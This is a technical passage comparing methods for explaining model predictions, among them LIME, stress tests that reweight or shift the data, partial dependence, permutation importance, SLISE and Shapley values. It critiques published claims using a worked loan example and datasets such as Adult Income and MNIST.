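Il Idrissi and colleagues tested their method on 15,390 experimental attempts to put out burning fuel with sound waves from loudspeakers. A neural network predicted whether the fire went out, using six features: fuel tank size, fuel type, distance to the flame, sound frequency, loudness, and airflow speed. It was right in 94% of the validation cases.

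The stress tests targeted only the airflow. In the original data, 80% of the airflow values were below 12 meters per second, and the network predicted success in every experiment with airflow above 12.3. The tests moved this 80% quantile to values between 9.5 and 14.5. Another 13 constraints held the minimum, the maximum and the lower part of the distribution in place.

As the quantile rose, the network predicted that a larger share of fires would go out. The further the quantile moved in either direction, the more predictions changed. Very small moves changed some predictions around 12 meters per second, but small moves changed none between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17 meters per second. The ranking of the features by importance hardly changed. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the network is robust except in a narrow band around its decision boundary, and they treat this as an argument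 for validating it.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because nobody knows which of the moved fires would have gone out. The model may be correct to change its prediction when the airflow is stronger, and may be wrong when it doesn't. The inputs may also be physically impossible. The experimenters chose the distance and the frequency but measured the airflow, which the sound waves produce. Changing only the airflow would mean that the same equipment at the same distance produced a different airflow.

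A second case, on river floods, suits the method better. Its outputs come from a simplified equation for river flow rather than a model fitted to examples. The test widened the range of river-bed roughness from 20–50 to 5–65, which no reweighting could have done, and also changed three other inputs. The average water level hardly moved, but the highest simulated level rose steeply.

### Adding the same amount to every record

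Monteiro and Loubes move records to meet a new mean instead of a new quantile. If the mean has to rise by Δ, the individual moves must average Δ, and their average square equals Δ² plus their variance. The optimal moves minimize this average square, so their variance is zero and every record moves by exactly Δ.

To raise the mean age in the loan table from 40 to 45, the projection makes each applicant five years older and changes nothing else. Because the applicants keep their debts, the mean output of f stays at 0.40, whereas reweighting reduced it to 0.29. Bachoc and colleagues objected to increasing a single variable step by step in this way, although Jean-Michel Loubes co-wrote both papers.

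Monteiro and Loubes applied the method to Adult Income with four kinds of model. The share of predicted high earners rose with education. It also rose with mean age until the mean was close to 50. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each income class, capital gains had the most influence. For gradient boosting, which includes XGBoost, raising education and working hours together also raised the share.

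The next experiment compared moving records with reweighting them, using XGBoost and 9,769 test records. Education had the strongest effect under both methods. Longer working hours also raised the share of predicted high earners under both, but more so under reweighting, probably because reweighting also brings in the other characteristics of people who work long hours. As the mean age rose, the share increased under reweighting but peaked around middle age when records were moved.

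Monteiro and Loubes call the peak a more realistic explanation. It resembles the way earnings often rise and fall over a career, but it doesn't describe the model better, because the two curves measure different things. The far end of the moved curve also depends on ages that are rare or absent in the training data. With the quantiles of Ethik AI's test set, τ = 1 adds about 24 years to everyone, so a 70-year-old becomes 94. A decision tree treats all ages above its highest age split alike, so the model's output for a 94-year-old may be the one it learned for people in their seventies.

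The moved records also require new predictions, so an auditor who has only past predictions can't use the method. With 20 stress levels besides zero, the 9,769 records need about 195,000 new predictions for each variable.

### Whether moved records are realistic

Monteiro and Loubes write that their method keeps the new records close to the original distribution, "ensuring in-distribution plausibility". But the Wasserstein distance measures how far the records move, and a record can move very little and still describe a person who could not exist. Lowering a capital gain from zero to minus one dollar barely increases the distance but produces an impossible value. Any stress that lowers the mean capital gain gives a negative value to everyone who had no gain.

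Age has the same problem. In Ethik AI's test set, τ = −1 lowers the mean age from 38.5 to 19 by making everyone 19.5 years younger. The 5% of people aged 19 or under then have negative ages, and a 30-year-old with a university degree and a full-time job becomes a ten-year-old with the same degree and job. Adding a constant leaves every correlation in the data unchanged, so unchanged correlations don't prove that the people are plausible. Small shifts do much less damage. For example, making everyone one year older produces few people whom a lender would find odd.

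Brightness is a more natural use of the method, since a change in lighting can affect every pixel. Monteiro and Loubes trained a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, and it reached 91% accuracy on the test images. They then added the same amount to every pixel and clipped any value that fell outside the valid range. Because clipping keeps black pixels from getting any darker, the average brightness of the darkened pictures falls by less than needed to reach the target.

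In the brightest pictures, the network predicted fewer sandals and sneakers, more ankle boots, and many more bags. Monteiro and Loubes call the increase in bags an improvement and attribute it to the handle becoming clearer. But they measured how often the network predicted each class, not how often it was right. One picture in ten shows a bag, so if the share of predicted bags rises well above 10%, the network must be mistaking other items for bags.

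Moved records have no true labels, so the reported figures are the share of predictions that stay the same, not error rates. Large shifts in age or education changed nearly 10% of the predictions on Adult Income. The strongest brightening changed almost 20% on Fashion-MNIST, while darkening had little effect. A prediction that stays the same may still be wrong, because the true label may have changed. For example, if a person had a university degree instead of a high-school diploma, their income might well be higher.

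This caution seems unnecessary for the pictures, since brightening a picture of a sandal doesn't change what it shows. Keeping the original labels also gives rough bounds on the accuracy. If 91% of the predictions were right and 20% then changed, at least 11% of all predictions must have gone from right to wrong, because only 9% were wrong to begin with. The accuracy on the brightest pictures is therefore between about 71% and 89%.

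*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a record keeps its original label when its values change. The method finds the smallest change to a data set that raises a model's average error to a chosen level, and it can change both the values and the weight of each record. Two settings determine the relative penalties for these two kinds of change. If the penalty for changing values is infinite, only the weights change, and if the penalty for reweighting is infinite, only the values do. When the measure is the error rate, a record that the model classifies correctly either moves just far enough to be misclassified or keeps its original values.

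Blanchet and colleagues reweight data to represent a changed mix of people, and move data points to represent corruption such as measurement errors. They cite evidence that models which cope well with a changed mix can still fail on corrupted data, so testing only one can miss a weakness. They assume that a moved point keeps its label, which fits corrupted data well. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the right decision about that applicant does not change. But if the applicant's income really falls by half, the lender might decide differently, and the old label may no longer be correct.

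## What each method means by influence

In the loan table, giving older applicants more weight lowered the average output of f from 0.40 to 0.29, while making every applicant five years older left it at 0.40. Both figures describe the influence of age on the same model. An analyst has to know what quantity each method estimates before comparing these figures with each other or with a LIME coefficient.

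### The slope of a response curve

Entropic projection gives record i a weight w_i proportional to exp(ξ × x_i), where x_i is its value of the stressed feature X. If ξ rises slightly, w_i changes at the rate w_i × (x_i − t), where t is the current weighted mean. Records above the mean gain weight and records below it lose weight. The mean of the feature therefore rises at the rate

Σ w_i × (x_i − t) × x_i = Var(X),

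and the average output changes at the rate

Σ w_i × (x_i − t) × f(X_i) = Cov(f, X).

The variance and the covariance both use the current weights. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the change in average output per unit of change in the mean:

slope = Cov(f, X) / Var(X).

This is also the formula for the slope of a least-squares line with X as its only feature. At zero stress all weights are equal, so a response curve starts with the slope of an ordinary regression of the predictions on X. In the loan table this slope is −0.022 per year of age. Over five years, that rate lowers the average output by 0.11, from 0.40 to 0.29. The slope changes as weight moves to other records, and by a mean age of 45 it is −0.021. For a yes-or-no feature, the ratio is the difference between the two groups' average outputs.

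LIME's coefficient also comes from a regression, but LIME fits all the selected features together, using variants generated around one case. For simplicity, suppose the analyst turns off discretisation and the penalty, centers the variants on the case, and adds independent normal noise to each feature. The proximity weights then only narrow the cloud of variants. Because the features are uncorrelated within the cloud, each coefficient is again a covariance divided by a variance, this time over the variants. Stein's lemma shows that, for normal noise, this ratio equals the average slope of f in that feature over the cloud.

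If the real features are jointly normal, the same lemma breaks down the initial slope of a response curve:

slope for x_j = Σ b_k × (average slope of f in x_k).

The sum runs over all features, and b_k is the amount by which x_k typically rises in the data when x_j rises by one unit, so b_j is 1. A response curve therefore includes the effects of every feature that tends to vary with the stressed one. It also averages over the whole population, while LIME averages over one neighborhood.

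### A feature that the model does not use

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are standard normal (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and the model is f = x_1. Records with a given x_2 have an average x_1 of 0.8 × x_2, so reweighting the data to raise the mean of x_2 by 1 raises the mean of x_1, and therefore the average prediction, by 0.8. LIME gives x_1 a coefficient of 1 and x_2 a coefficient of 0, whichever case it explains. Adding 1 to every record's x_2, as in the Wasserstein projection of Monteiro and Loubes, also leaves the predictions unchanged, because the model doesn't use x_2.

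LIME would still give x_2 a coefficient of zero if the noise also had a correlation of 0.8, because x_1 alone would fit the outputs perfectly. Independence matters when the surrogate leaves out x_1, for instance because the analyst limited the number of features. With correlated noise, x_2 would then get a coefficient of 0.8.

Reweighting can adjust for x_1 in a similar way. The analyst raises the mean of x_2 while holding the mean of x_1 at zero. The initial slope is then the coefficient of x_2 in a regression of the predictions on both features, which is 0 in this example. The adjustment reduces precision because few records combine a high x_2 with an average x_1. Raising the mean of x_2 by 1 leaves an effective sample of 37% of the records without the adjustment and 6% with it.

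Holding an average fixed is also weaker than holding each person's value fixed. In the loan table, regressing the outputs on age alone gives age a coefficient of −0.022 per year, but regressing them on age and debt together gives +0.017. If the mean debt ratio stayed at 32%, the average predicted refusal would therefore start to rise with age, even though f has no age term and changing the age on a form has no effect. The output of f rises faster at high debts than at low ones. A straight line cannot fit that curve, and the regression attributes the remainder to age because age and debt have a correlation of −0.99.

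Bachoc and colleagues propose forcing the covariance of the two features to zero. In the example with f = x_1, this alone does not change the average prediction, because the mean of x_1 stays the same. The analyst must then stress the mean of x_2, starting from the new weights, which gives a slope of 0. Before this second stress, the effective sample is 36% of the records.

Without such a check, a response curve is a poor guide to which variables to change. Bachoc and colleagues write that their curves show which variables to raise or lower to change a decision. But here changing x_2 has no effect on any decision, even though its curve rises steeply.

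### An effect that averages out

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are independent, x_2 has mean zero, and f = x_1 × x_2. Raising x_1 increases the output for people with a positive x_2 and decreases it for people with a negative one. If the mean of x_1 rises to d, the average prediction is d times the mean of x_2, so it stays at zero. The response curve for x_1 is flat, although x_1 affects the prediction for almost everyone.

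LIME explains the output for one person at a time. Around the point (1, 2), x_2 is close to 2, so the output rises by about 2 for each unit of x_1, and the coefficient is 2. Around (1, −2), it is −2. Getting these coefficients requires the setting that centers the variants on the case. By default, the software centers them on the training mean. With the default kernel width, the weighted variants for (1, 2) then have an average x_2 of 0.94, so the coefficient of x_1 is 0.94 instead of 2, even with discretisation turned off.

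| Measure of influence | x_2 when f = x_1 (correlation 0.8) | x_1 when f = x_1 × x_2 (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting to raise the feature's mean by 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The same, with the other feature's mean held at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding 1 to the feature in every record | 0 | 0 |
| LIME's coefficient at the point (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |

Reweighting can detect the interaction if the analyst stresses the covariance of the two features instead of a mean. With both means held at zero, the average of x_1 × x_2 equals the covariance, so raising the covariance from 0 to 0.5 raises the average prediction from 0 to 0.5. In general, if the average prediction is plotted against the covariance, the initial slope of the curve is the coefficient of x_1 × x_2 in a regression of the predictions on x_1, x_2 and their product. The curve is flat for a model that only adds the two features.

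However, larger covariance stresses can produce false alarms. In this example, the weights that raise the covariance to 0.5 also raise the variance of each feature from 1 to 1.21. The average prediction of a model f = x_1² would therefore rise from 1 to 1.21, even though the model does not use x_2. Holding the averages of x_1² and x_2² fixed as well removes this effect.

Monteiro and Loubes call a feature's influence positive if its curve rises with the stress level, and they treat features whose curves lie above the others as more influential. The flat curve for x_1 × x_2 shows that a feature can affect the output without having a positive or negative influence. Ranking features by the height of their curves also fails for a feature that strongly lowers the output, because its curve lies below all the others to the right of zero.

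### Marginal plots and partial dependence

Statisticians had already seen the problem of the unused feature in marginal plots, which show the average prediction among records with each value of a feature. For the model f = x_1, which doesn't use x_2, the marginal plot of x_2 is still a straight line with a slope of 0.8. A response curve averages the heights of this plot using weights that shift from low values of the feature to high ones, so any influence attributed to the wrong feature in the plot also appears in the curve.

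A partial dependence plot avoids this by entering the same value of x_2 in every record and averaging the predictions. The plot is flat for x_2 because the model doesn't use it. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model, the plot's slope equals the feature's coefficient however strongly the features correlate. But the plot also averages in predictions for unlikely records. At x_2 = 3, it includes people with an x_1 of −2, whose expected x_2, given the correlation, is about −1.6, more than seven standard deviations away. A linear model returns sensible predictions for such records, but a random forest may not.

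A partial dependence plot averages many curves, each tracing one record's prediction as the feature changes. Hooker and Mentch consider a compromise, averaging only the parts of these curves that lie close to real data, but warn that it could be strongly misleading. At high values of x_2, the remaining parts belong to records with a high x_1, so the average would climb with x_2, as it does in a marginal plot, even though every individual curve is flat.

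Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed the accumulated local effects plot, which largely avoids both problems. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow bands. For the real records in each band, the analyst calculates how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the band's lower edge to its upper edge, averages these changes, and adds up the averages from band to band. Because each record moves only a short distance and is compared only with itself, the plot for x_2 is flat. The method does require new queries to f.

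### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who work with Shapley values also disagree about the choice between 0.8 and 0 for the unused feature. For a person with x_1 = x_2 = 1, the version that preserves correlations between features gives x_2 a value of 0.4, and the version that breaks them gives it 0. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

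Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output in a straightforward technical sense, regardless of how the features are related in the world. If a rule forbids a lender from using a certain field, the right test is to change that field alone. A model that does not use the field should pass, even if the field correlates closely with others.

Janzing and colleagues' numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They used 10,299 records of smartphone motion-sensor data, each with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with each feature's true contribution. The version that breaks the links between features had smaller errors. But they defined the true contribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which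 is exactly what that version calculates for a linear model, so the result gives no reason to prefer it to someone who rejects the definition.

The best argument for letting explanations reflect correlations in the data comes from features that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they explained its predictions, they included a fifth feature, body mass index, which was not an input. Shapley values that preserve correlations gave body mass index some of the credit and reduced the credit of the other features. This is false as a description of the formula, but it shows that the predictions vary with body mass.

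An auditor may need to know how a model's predictions differ across a protected trait, even if the trait is not an input. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its forms but keeps the postcode, and its model then refuses 30% of one group and 20% of another. A stress test can still measure this difference if ethnicity is recorded separately, because the method needs only the prediction and the trait for each record. The slope is 10 percentage points, the gap between the two refusal rates. LIME cannot perturb ethnicity because it is not an input to the model. It may give the postcode a large coefficient, but the explanation does not link the postcode to ethnicity.

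The slope does not show how the difference arises. The difference could come from the postcode or from debts that differ between the groups, and the law may treat these two causes differently. An auditor could use the stress test to find the difference and LIME to find which entries on the form affect the output for particular applicants. Chen and colleagues also concede that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can find proxies. The slope formula supports this, since the initial slope is a rescaled correlation between the trait and the predictions.

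Hooker and Mentch prefer to train a second model. A later version of their paper, with Zhou as a third author, has a title stating that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The analyst removes or shuffles a feature, trains again, and measures how much accuracy falls. In a test on hourly bike rental records with 14 features, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it but kept the original random forest. It ranked low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because other columns carry much of the same information.

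Retraining measures whether a feature contributes information that the others lack, not how much the model already in use depends on it. If two columns are nearly identical, removing either one and retraining barely reduces accuracy, so both look unimportant even if the existing model depends heavily on one of them. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing such features in pairs as well. But an outside auditor usually can't retrain a lender's model.

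LIME's standard sampler draws each column separately, so it can produce combinations that no real record has. This contradicts the claim that local methods such as LIME do not suffer from extrapolation, although the claim does hold for an exact slope at a single point.

Part of the conflict cannot be resolved. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated (collinear), no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a proof checker, has verified the proof. Its four-line core starts from the Rashomon property, which is that different models can fit the same data about equally well.

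For example, two features might always be equal, with one model returning x_1 and another returning x_2. A ranking that is faithful to each model puts x_1 first for one and x_2 first for the other, so it is not stable across models. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. LIME's coefficients would follow each model's formula and reverse their order between the two. The response curves would be the same for both features and both models, so they would be stable but could not show which feature a model uses.

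### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how f behaves near one case, for example whether raising a feature a little would raise the output. They prove that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at this. A method is complete if the attributions of all features add up to the case's output minus the average output. It is linear if, when f is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Two such methods are Shapley values that break the links between features and integrated gradients, which averages the slope of f along a path from a reference input to the case.

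The loan table shows the problem with completeness. Since f depends only on debt, the debt ratio must receive the whole difference between A's output and the average, which is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Suppose another model matches f for debts close to A's 45% but returns 0.95 for the other four applicants. The average output is then 0.92, so the attribution for A's debt becomes −0.12. The sign changes even though both models respond identically to a small change in A's debt. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behavior near a case can occur with any attribution value.

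The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, including neural networks of moderate size, and it concerns the worst case. If a test based on the attribution detects at least 90% of the models in which a feature matters locally, then for some model in which the feature does not matter, the test raises a false alarm with a probability of at least 90%. Such tests might work better on models from ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

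The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the difference between the case's output and the average. In the experiments, LIME and two methods based on slopes did much better than guessing on some of the tables, failed on others, and were close to guessing on the images. However, the version of LIME in the paper's appendix lacks the usual constant term, so its coefficients have to account for the level of the output as well as its slope. For example, if a model always returned 0.5 and its only feature had a value of 2, this version with the paper's settings would give that feature a coefficient of about 0.2 instead of 0. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how standard LIME would perform.

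A similar argument applies to LIME whenever its perturbed inputs fall outside the region that interests the user. Changing f only outside that region could give the coefficient any chosen value. Narrowing the neighborhood reduces this problem for LIME but not for a complete method, whose attributions always depend on the average output over distant inputs.

The theorem does not cover response curves either, because they do not assign a number to a single case. A more basic limit is that two models that agree on every record have identical response curves, even if the models differ between the records.

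Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01 or more. Their formula shows that five random queries detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

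### Effects in the world

Neither measure alone gives the effect of changing a person's circumstances, because that effect depends on why the inputs are correlated. Suppose x_1 is income and x_2 is years of schooling, both rescaled to be standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The model uses only income. LIME gives schooling an influence of zero, while reweighting gives it 0.8. If schooling raises income and nothing else connects them, an additional unit of schooling raises both income and the prediction by 0.8, so reweighting gives the right number. If they are related only because wealthy families provide more of both, additional schooling leaves income and the prediction unchanged, and LIME's zero is right.

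The data and the model can be identical in both situations, so no calculation on them can decide between the two answers. An analyst needs outside knowledge of what causes what. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, which states that measuring feature importance "needs causal context". Janzing and colleagues' causal claim concerns the program's inputs, and they state that it does not extend to the features of real people.

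Causal claims about x_1 require further assumptions. Suppose the other inputs include every common cause of x_1 and the outcome Y, and x_1 does not change any of them. Then the effect on Y of setting x_1 to a new value is the average outcome at that value, taken over the usual distribution of the other inputs. A partial dependence plot estimates this average if f predicts outcomes accurately even for rare combinations of inputs. A response curve would instead require x_1 to vary as if assigned at random, so that people with high and low values differ only in x_1 and its consequences.

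A feature can affect a model's prediction without affecting the outcome. In the medical data that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. LIME could correctly show that a model's output depends on the ID number, and a stress test could correctly show that the predicted share of sick patients rises with it. But giving a patient a new number would change the prediction without changing the patient's health.

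## From one case to a population

LIME explains one case with generated inputs, and reweighting describes a population with observed records. SLISE also explains one case but uses only observed records, while partial dependence and permutation importance describe a population with generated inputs.

| Scope | Generated inputs | Observed records |
|---|---|---|
| One case | LIME | SLISE, regression on nearby records |
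| A population | Partial dependence, permutation importance, Wasserstein projection | Reweighting by entropic projection |

Like LIME, the other methods that generate inputs need new queries to f.

### Explaining one case with real records

*SAFE ML* (2019) lists three ways to make a simple model local: simulate new inputs, reweight the original data, or keep only a subset of it. LIME simulates inputs. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, keep a subset. Their method, SLISE, looks for a linear formula that matches f exactly at the case and comes within a tolerance ε of f's output for as many real records as possible. It works in three steps:

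1. Subtract the case's values and output from those of every record, so that any linear formula without a constant term passes through the case. If the outputs are probabilities, convert them to log-odds first.
2. Find the coefficients that minimise Σ (r_i²/n − ε²) plus a penalty on large coefficients. Here r_i is the gap between the formula and f for record i, and the sum includes only records whose gap is at most ε.
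3. Report the coefficients and the records that the formula fits.

Each record within the tolerance lowers the sum by about ε². The r_i²/n terms total at most ε², so, ignoring the penalty, fitting one more record always counts for at least as much as fitting the others more closely. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, so the software solves a smoothed version of the problem and gradually brings it closer to the original.

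Suppose an analyst uses SLISE to explain applicant A's output of 0.80 by debt alone, working directly with probabilities for simplicity. With a tolerance of 0.06, a line that rises by 0.03 per percentage point of debt fits all five applicants. With a tolerance of 0.03, no line through A fits more than two others. The best one, by a small margin, has a slope of 0.029 and fits D and E, whose debts are the furthest from A's. The output changes by 0.04 per point between A and B, the applicant most like A.

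This can happen because SLISE compares outputs and ignores how far apart the records are. Björklund and colleagues consider a good distance measure hard to define. Their explanations are local in that they pass through the case, but the records they fit may be far from it. In their experiments, Björklund and colleagues chose tolerances that about half of the data set would meet. An analyst should therefore check which records the formula fits before treating it as a description of the records near the case.

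Using real records has clear advantages in some fields. When Björklund and colleagues explained a classifier of particle jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision, artificial records could have violated the conservation of energy. An analyst can also change the question by choosing which records to include. To explain why a network classified a handwritten digit as a 2 rather than a 3, the researchers gave SLISE only images of 2s and 3s.

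SLISE's formulas came within 0.1 of f for more of the other records than those of LIME or SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, but this is close to what SLISE optimises. A more independent test measured how much f's output changed when the features that each explanation ranked highest were altered. SLISE did about as well as the others, even though this test uses generated inputs. At the explained case, LIME's surrogate was sometimes further from f than a single linear model fitted to the whole data set was. Repeated runs of SLISE agreed less well when there were few records relative to the number of features.

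Like reweighting, SLISE has trouble with correlated features. With a tolerance of 0.11, a line based on age alone also fits all five loan applicants, although f ignores age. Only a new query can show which of the correlated features the model uses. Björklund and colleagues ran a new query to check their explanation of the digit 2, which emphasised the horizontal stroke at the bottom. They drew an image containing only that stroke, and the network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2.

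A simpler way to use real records is to keep them all, weight each by its closeness to the case, and fit a linear regression to f's outputs. This is LIME with real records in place of generated variants, and Burger's local resampling is similar. *Collective LIME* (Romero Morales, 2025) uses such regressions with weights of exp(−½ × distance²).

Close neighbors become scarce as the number of columns grows. If each column has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two randomly chosen records averages 2 per column. The average is 26 for the 13 columns of Boston Housing, and a record at that distance has a weight of about 0.000002. With five columns, the weight at the average squared distance is 0.007. An analyst with many columns has to select a few of them or accept a much wider neighborhood.

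### Describing a population with generated inputs

The partial dependence of f on one feature is the average output when every record gets the same value v for that feature:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other values of record i).

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. With 10,000 records and 21 values, each feature takes 210,000 queries. In the loan table, the curve for age is a horizontal line at 0.40, because changing the ages does not change any output.

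As with response curves, a horizontal line can come from strong effects that cancel. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) generated 1,000 records in which the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of x_2 if x_3 is zero or more, and falls by 5 if x_3 is negative. Each group has roughly half the records, so the average slope is about 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. They trained a model based on decision trees, and its partial dependence on x_2 was nearly flat even though x_2 affected almost every prediction.

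Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots reveal differences that an average curve can hide by drawing each record's curve behind it, which takes no additional queries. In one example with a nearly flat average curve, about half of the individual curves rise and half fall. On Boston Housing, the average curve for the age of the homes was also nearly flat, but the individual curves showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall elsewhere. For some areas, these differences added up to about 14% of the full range of prices.

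Permutation importance measures errors instead of outputs. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) defines it as the increase in prediction error when one feature's values are shuffled. The analyst measures the error rate, shuffles the column, queries f on the altered records and measures the error rate again. This requires the true labels as well as access to f. Averaging over several shuffles makes the result less dependent on chance.

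Shuffling the ages in the loan table changes no prediction, so age has an importance of zero. Shuffling the debt ratios gives each applicant a 40% chance of a predicted refusal. The predictions are then wrong 60% of the time for the three applicants whom the lender refused and 40% of the time for the two whom it approved. The average error rate rises from 20% to 52%, so debt has an importance of 32 percentage points.

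Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling can exaggerate the importance of correlated features because it creates unlikely combinations of values. One remedy is to exchange values only between similar records. In a simulation from *TRIP* (2025), two correlated features scored much higher with ordinary shuffling than with restricted shuffling, while the scores of independent features hardly differed. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also reports lower scores when shuffling is restricted.

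*TRIP* presents the restricted scores as more accurate, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that they can substantially understate a feature's importance. The loan table gives an extreme example. If applicants may swap debt ratios only with someone of similar age, A can swap with B, and D with E. Neither swap changes a predicted decision, so debt scores zero even though f uses only debt. The restricted score measures what debt adds once the applicant's age is known, so an auditor who wants to know what f relies on needs the unrestricted score.

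### Combining many LIME explanations

The simplest way to extend LIME to a population is to explain many cases and average the coefficients. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, a LIME explanation with a narrow neighborhood centered on the case would give x_2 a coefficient near 5 for about half of the records and near −5 for the rest. The average is about zero, as it was for partial dependence. Averaging the absolute values gives about 5, which shows that x_2 matters but not the direction of its effect.

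In the original LIME paper, a word's overall importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients over all texts. This favors common words. A word with a coefficient of 0.01 in each of 10,000 texts scores √100 = 10, while a word with a coefficient of 0.5 in each of 50 texts scores √25 = 5.

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested this measure on a classifier of short reviews and on one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They deleted words from each text in order of overall importance and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The original ranking did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better at all for the first few words. Dividing each word's total by the number of texts in which it had a coefficient worked much better. For the 20 topics,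 the best ranking favored words whose coefficients were concentrated in a few topics.

LIME explanations of many cases can also be averaged into a curve for each feature. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) multiply each LIME coefficient by the difference between the case's value and the feature's mean, then average these contributions within each of 20 bands of the feature's values. They add up the curves for all features and check how well the sum reproduces f on new records. They prove that partial dependence curves give the best possible sum when the features are independent. On real data with dependent features, curves built from SHAP did best. No sum of single-feature curves can reproduce an effect like that of x_2, whose sign depends on another feature.

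Instead of averaging, an analyst can show a few well-chosen cases. The original LIME paper uses a procedure called submodular pick for this. The user decides how many explanations to read, and the procedure repeatedly adds the case whose explanation contributes the most important features not yet shown. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage of important features. In one test, crowd workers read explanations of six posts from each of two classifiers and judged which classifier would work better on new data. They were right more often when submodular pick had selected the posts than when the posts were selected at random.

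However, submodular pick uses the importance measure that van der Linden and colleagues found to be weak, and it ignores the signs of the coefficients. Once it has shown a case in which x_2 raises the output, a case in which x_2 lowers the output adds nothing to the coverage, so the user may never see the opposite effect.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a small set of local surrogates and matches each record with the one that fits it best. Two surrogates would be enough to capture the opposite effects of x_2. In tests on 12 data sets, about five surrogates could often reproduce f as well as 500. A new record gets the surrogate of its nearest training record, which doesn't always work well. On Adult Income, a single linear model for everyone matched f more closely on new records than the full set of local surrogates did.

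Collective LIME gives each case its own coefficients but makes all the surrogates use the same small set of features. Romero Morales assigns each feature a cost and looks for the set with the smallest total error within a budget. The algorithm estimates how much each feature reduces the error, selects the best combination within the budget, and repeats the calculation starting from that combination. A lender could use this to base every applicant's explanation on the same five entries of the form, which would make the explanations easier to compare. But an entry that decides the outcome for only a few applicants may reduce the total error too little to be included, and those applicants' explanations would omit the real reason.

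### The comparison on handwritten digits

Bachoc and colleagues compared reweighting with averaged LIME and SHAP explanations on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 60,000 images, and it correctly classified more than 99% of the 10,000 test images. For each of the 784 pixels, they reweighted the test images to make that pixel's average brightness high and then low, and recorded how the share of images predicted as each digit changed. This gave a pixel map for each digit.

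The calculation took about 10 seconds on a laptop. Averaging explanations over all test images of sevens took about 7 hours with LIME and 10 hours with SHAP. The test set contains about a thousand sevens, so LIME took roughly 25 seconds per image.

Much of the difference in speed comes from reusing predictions, which LIME cannot do. An analyst could shorten LIME's 7 hours to about 40 minutes by averaging over only 100 sevens, though the result would be less precise. But LIME's 7 hours covered only one digit, while the reweighting method covered all ten in 10 seconds.

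The methods also measure different things. LIME estimates which parts of an image of a seven make the network recognise it as a seven. Reweighting measures how much more often the network predicts a seven among images that are bright at a certain pixel. Because the network is right more than 99% of the time, the true labels would give almost the same reweighting maps as its predictions, and so would any other classifier of similar accuracy, whichever pixels it used. The maps therefore describe where people put ink when writing each digit at least as much as they describe the network.

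For this reason, the maps don't justify Bachoc and colleagues' conclusion that the network identifies a 6 mainly by its bottom part. The maps also don't justify their claim that the pixels at the edges have no impact on the predictions. These pixels are blank in almost every image, so no reweighting can make them bright, and the maps cannot show how the network would respond if they were.

Bachoc and colleagues found the averaged LIME map less sharp than their own and the SHAP map harder to interpret. They compared the maps by eye for a single digit, without a numerical measure. Some blurring is expected because LIME usually works with patches rather than single pixels, and people write sevens in different positions and at different angles. A sharper map is easier to read but does not necessarily describe the network more accurately.

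### What a curve cannot tell an applicant

A population curve is the same for everyone, so it cannot explain why the model predicted refusal for one applicant. Suppose a model predicts refusal for anyone with a debt ratio above 40% or at least two past defaults. In a typical group of applicants, the response curves for debt and for defaults would both rise. But the curves would not show that the model predicts refusal for one applicant with little debt because of three past defaults, and for another with no defaults because of heavy debt.

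A curve can also suggest a false reason for a decision. A lender who sees the response curve for age in the loan table might tell applicant A that being young counted against them, although f does not use age. The lender could make the curve more specific to A by giving most of the weight to people who resemble A in every respect, but this soon leaves only a few records.

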